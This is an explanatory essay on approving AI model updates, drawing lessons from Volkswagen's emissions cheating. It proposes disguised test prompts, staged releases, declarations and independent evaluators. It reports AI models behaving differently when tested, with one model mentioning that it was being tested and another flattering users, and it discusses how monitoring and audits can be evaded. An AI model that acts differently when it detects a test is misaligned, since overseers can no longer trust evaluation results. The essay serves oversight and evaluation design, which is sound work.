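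## What do the two cases imply for approving AI model updates?

The two cases imply that a developer should not release an update just because it did well on a fixed set of tests. Volkswagen's cars and Huawei's phones did well on theirs, and outsiders found the problem only by changing how the test looked or by measuring ordinary use. A developer can do both before an update reaches most users. Better measurement would not have solved every problem at Volkswagen, where staff filed false declarations and managers overruled engineers, so a developer also needs rules for its paperwork and staff.

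None of the measures below requires proof that a developer meant to cheat, because an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

### Run the same prompts in disguise

Phone reviewers checked for cheating by running a benchmark under a second name and comparing the scores. A developer can similarly test an updated model with two versions of each prompt, the known one and one that looks like ordinary traffic. A typical safety test might describe an invented company, give the model an opportunity to misbehave and mention that nobody is watching. The disguised version would put the same opportunity within a long, untidy coding job like those customers send. The same grader would mark both answers without knowing which version the model had received.

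Suppose a gate has 1,000 prompts, and the developer releases an update only if the model fails no more than 3 per cent of them. In this invented example, the results are:

| | Passes in disguise | Fails in disguise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the known form** | 930 | 50 | 980 |
| **Fails in the known form** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The model fails 2 per cent of the prompts in their known form, which is below the 3 per cent limit, so it passes the gate. It fails 6 per cent of the same prompts when they are disguised.

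To find out whether luck could explain the difference, the developer looks at the 60 prompts that the model failed in only one form:

difference = (50 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points

standard error = √(50 + 10 − 40² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.76 points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 2.5 to 5.5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation and the developer should hold back the update. This assumes that the prompts fail independently. If the developer wrote 50 scenarios with 20 variations of each, a few bad scenarios could account for all the extra failures, and the correct interval would be wider.

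The 10 prompts that the model failed only in the known form also matter, because a developer that saw only the results for that form might spend weeks fixing a fault that users never encounter. Models in OpenAI's Codex study similarly did worse in the test than in real use.

The main weakness is that disguising a prompt can also make it longer, messier and harder. A developer can estimate this effect by rewording some prompts so that they still look like tests. If that raises failures by 1 point, rewording alone could explain about 1 of the 4 points. The developer also needs experts, or another model, to write good disguises.

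OpenAI came close to this method in the Codex study, which it published as research.

### Measure the update in ordinary use

Even a well-disguised test only approximates what users do. The West Virginia team avoided this problem by driving the cars on real roads. An AI developer can do the same with a staged release. It gives the update to a small random share of users, keeps everyone else on the old version and counts failures in both groups. If the new version does no worse, the developer extends it to more users.

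During a staged release, the developer should count specific faults it has chosen beforehand, such as encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update showed that user ratings are not enough.

Ruling out rare faults requires large trials. If a trial of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a fault that affects 1 conversation in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the fault affects 1 in 1,000, a trial of that size would expose about 30 people to it, unless the developer noticed and stopped early. That may be acceptable for flattery but not for advice that could get someone killed, so the developer has to look for the most dangerous faults before any user sees the update.

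Somebody also has to examine the conversations, which may contain medical or financial details. Software can do most of the checking, and the developer can remove names. The developer can also ask users for consent, but those who consent may differ from those who refuse. Outsiders can see even less. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR, the outside evaluator with the widest access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

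Replaying old jobs avoids some of these problems. When OpenAI reran its employees' Codex jobs with new models, no customer received the answers. But OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and a replay cannot show how a user would have responded to a different answer.

### Declare anything that treats tests differently

American carmakers must declare every device that alters their emissions controls, and this duty helped to expose Volkswagen even though the company had ignored it. An AI developer could sign a similar declaration before the gate opens, listing:

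- test prompts or answers that it has found in the training data
- training that rewarded the model for doing well on a particular test or ranking
- differences between the model in the test and the model users get, such as extra instructions, a filter or more time to reason

Meta would have had to declare that its Llama 4 ranking entry was tuned for chat and differed from the version it was releasing. Once its audit found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce some answers to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI would have had to declare that too.

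METR tried something similar before GPT-5's release, when it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. Like the carmakers' declarations, the checklist is useful only if the company answers truthfully.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators took part. But a developer could write a truthful summary without mentioning that the model had behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use.

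The law also lets the developer decide which updates need a report. A version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website requires large developers to describe how they determine when a model has changed enough to need one. A developer could decide that an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 was too small to report.

A developer may not know that its model has learned to recognise a test, in which case it cannot declare it. A declaration still makes a later investigation easier, because outsiders who find an undeclared difference can show that the declaration was wrong without proving intent, as the EPA could with Fiat Chrysler.

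### Test the version that ships, and test it again

An approval gate can avoid the problem with Meta's ranking entry by testing the version that ships, including its standing instructions, its filters and the setting for how long the model reasons. OpenAI's first step against GPT-4o's flattery was to change the standing instructions, so a few sentences can alter a model's behaviour enough to make earlier test results out of date.

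The developer can deal with this by fingerprinting the whole package. A program calculates a short code from the files, and the code changes if anybody alters any of them. Approval covers one fingerprint, and the release system blocks any package that doesn't match it. To reduce testing, a small change could trigger a short set of tests and a large one the full set.

Only some outside testers get the final version of a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI said it had given assessors both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final launch candidates of its o3 model.

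The reasoning setting matters too. For the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most usage happens there, and tested the model's abilities at the highest. This is much better than testing a mode that few people use. But it doesn't show whether the model is as safe for users who choose more reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra more often mentioned being tested when it ran at its highest setting. Running the safety tests at both ends would roughly double their cost.

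The EPA's checks on used cars are a precedent for testing models after release. A trained model does not wear out like a catalyst, but people find new uses for it and developers connect it to new tools. Repeat tests need new prompts, because the EPA's later checks reused the published test cycles and so failed to detect Volkswagen's cheating. Retesting can only limit the harm from a bad update, so the developer also has to keep the previous version ready to restore.

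### Give outsiders ordinary access

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagens without asking Volkswagen. Outsiders can do something similar with a released AI model by opening ordinary accounts and sending it disguised prompts. But the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can see every prompt and who sent it, whereas Volkswagen could not monitor a rented Jetta in Los Angeles. Outside testers therefore need accounts that the developer cannot link to them, and the developer's promise not to block testing accounts or treat them differently.

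Such accounts show what users get, but not how the developer trained the model or what happened before release. Most of the agreements made with outside evaluators in late 2026 concern training and pre-release work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic opened its systems to METR in October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describe narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

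| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with limited access to models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
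| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and some internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He is glad the programme exists but argues it falls short of Altman's promise.

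Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

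Wider access does not mean that the public sees the evidence. In November, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help rival developers. METR could list important evidence it was not able to discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions.

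Outside review is still useful under these limits. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR published this criticism even though Anthropic had given it access.

The developers also choose their evaluators, as European carmakers chose their test firms. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer could still decline to invite a harsh critic back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In Formosa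 Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian points out that it is unsettled who will pay for a larger system.

### The White House accord and the Illinois audit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which all six companies signed. Each company is to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though the accord states that its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump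 but did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, its own tests. European carmakers had less freedom, since they all had to pass the same official test.

The Illinois law is stricter. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the state.

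The law would do little about most of the failures described here. It covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping to build a weapon or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but not flattery. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own published framework, and need not test the model. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and negligible for the largest.

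The bigger difference from the Volkswagen case is that California's regulator could refuse approval. METR can criticise Anthropic, and an Illinois auditor can report a violation, but neither can stop an update.

### Make an honest failure cheap for staff

At Volkswagen, admitting that the engine could not meet the limit would probably have cost the engineers more than keeping quiet.

The same calculation applies to the person who signs off an AI update. In an invented example, an employee who reports a failed test suffers a loss of 10, from a missed bonus and bad relations with a manager. Hiding the failure leads to a loss of 50 if somebody finds out, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. The expected loss from hiding it is 5, so the employee does better by hiding it. If the company stops linking bonuses to launch dates and the loss from reporting falls to 2, reporting becomes the better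 choice. Raising the chance of discovery to 30 per cent would also make reporting better, because the expected loss from hiding would rise to 15.

A developer can make problems easier to report in several ways. The people who run the approval tests can report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Managers can plan for failure by keeping the old version in service, so that a failed test delays the new product instead of cancelling it. AI developers have an advantage over Volkswagen, which had no compliant engine to fall back on. A developer could also pause a release when a tester raises a doubt in writing, until somebody answers it. This might have delayed the GPT-4o update.

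Recent events at OpenAI show how hard this may be. The company fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to the CNBC report. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, staff who believe that talking to an evaluator is risky will probably say less.

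California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the claim.

The Illinois law will bar developers from using contracts or policies to silence employees who disclose violations of it, and will require large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. These duties begin in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They protect an employee who reports a violation of the law, but probably not one who says that an update flatters people. A law also can't easily stop a manager from passing over a difficult colleague for promotion.

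Letting staff fail updates without penalty also has a downside for the company. They may fail too many, and users then wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. A developer can watch for this by checking how many of the blocked updates had a real fault.

### Objections

**Data from real use are noisy**, and collecting more does not always help. Suppose the old and new versions each handle a million conversations, and the new one has a harmful fault in 100 of them. A checking program catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless conversations. It flags about 10,000 for the old version and 10,090 for the new one. Chance alone moves the difference between two such counts by about 140, so nobody would notice the extra 90.

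If the checker wrongly flags only 1 conversation in 10,000, the counts of flagged conversations are about 100 and 190. Chance typically shifts that difference of 90 by about 17, so the fault is obvious. The developer should improve the checker before enlarging the trial, and have people read a sample of the conversations it flags.

**The model may recognise the disguise.** This is the most serious objection, because a model that sees through the disguise could score the same in both forms, which would hide any gap. The renamed-app test also misses phones that react to the type of work. Developers can measure the problem by mixing disguised prompts with real traffic and asking the model which is which, much as *EvalDetectBench* does. A good disguise brings the model's score on this task close to 0.5, the level of guessing, though the model might still use signals that it doesn't reveal when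 asked.

A large gap is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a small one only weakly suggests that the model is safe. When the gap is small, real use is the better check because the prompts are not disguised. Developers should also keep the disguised prompts out of training, or the model may learn to recognise them too.

**Hidden tests make models harder to compare.** If each developer keeps its prompts secret, outsiders can't compare two companies' models and have to trust the reported scores. The EPA avoids this by using secret tests alongside its published cycles. An approval process for AI updates can likewise use public tests to compare models and hidden tests to measure the gap between public and hidden scores. The developer could publish each hidden set after retiring it so that outsiders can check the old results, but it would then have to pay for a new set each time.

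**Audits can become another predictable test.** An annual audit that always checks the same documents lets a developer prepare for it, much as Volkswagen prepared for the emissions cycles. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing what to examine and making that choice late. Suppose a developer ships 50 updates in a year, three of them with a serious hidden fault. An auditor that examines five updates at random has about a 28 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. If the developer knows in advance which five will be examined, it can take more care with those, and the chance could fall to almost zero.

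Current agreements give evaluators only some of this freedom. METR will set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest training run, but only within that run. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
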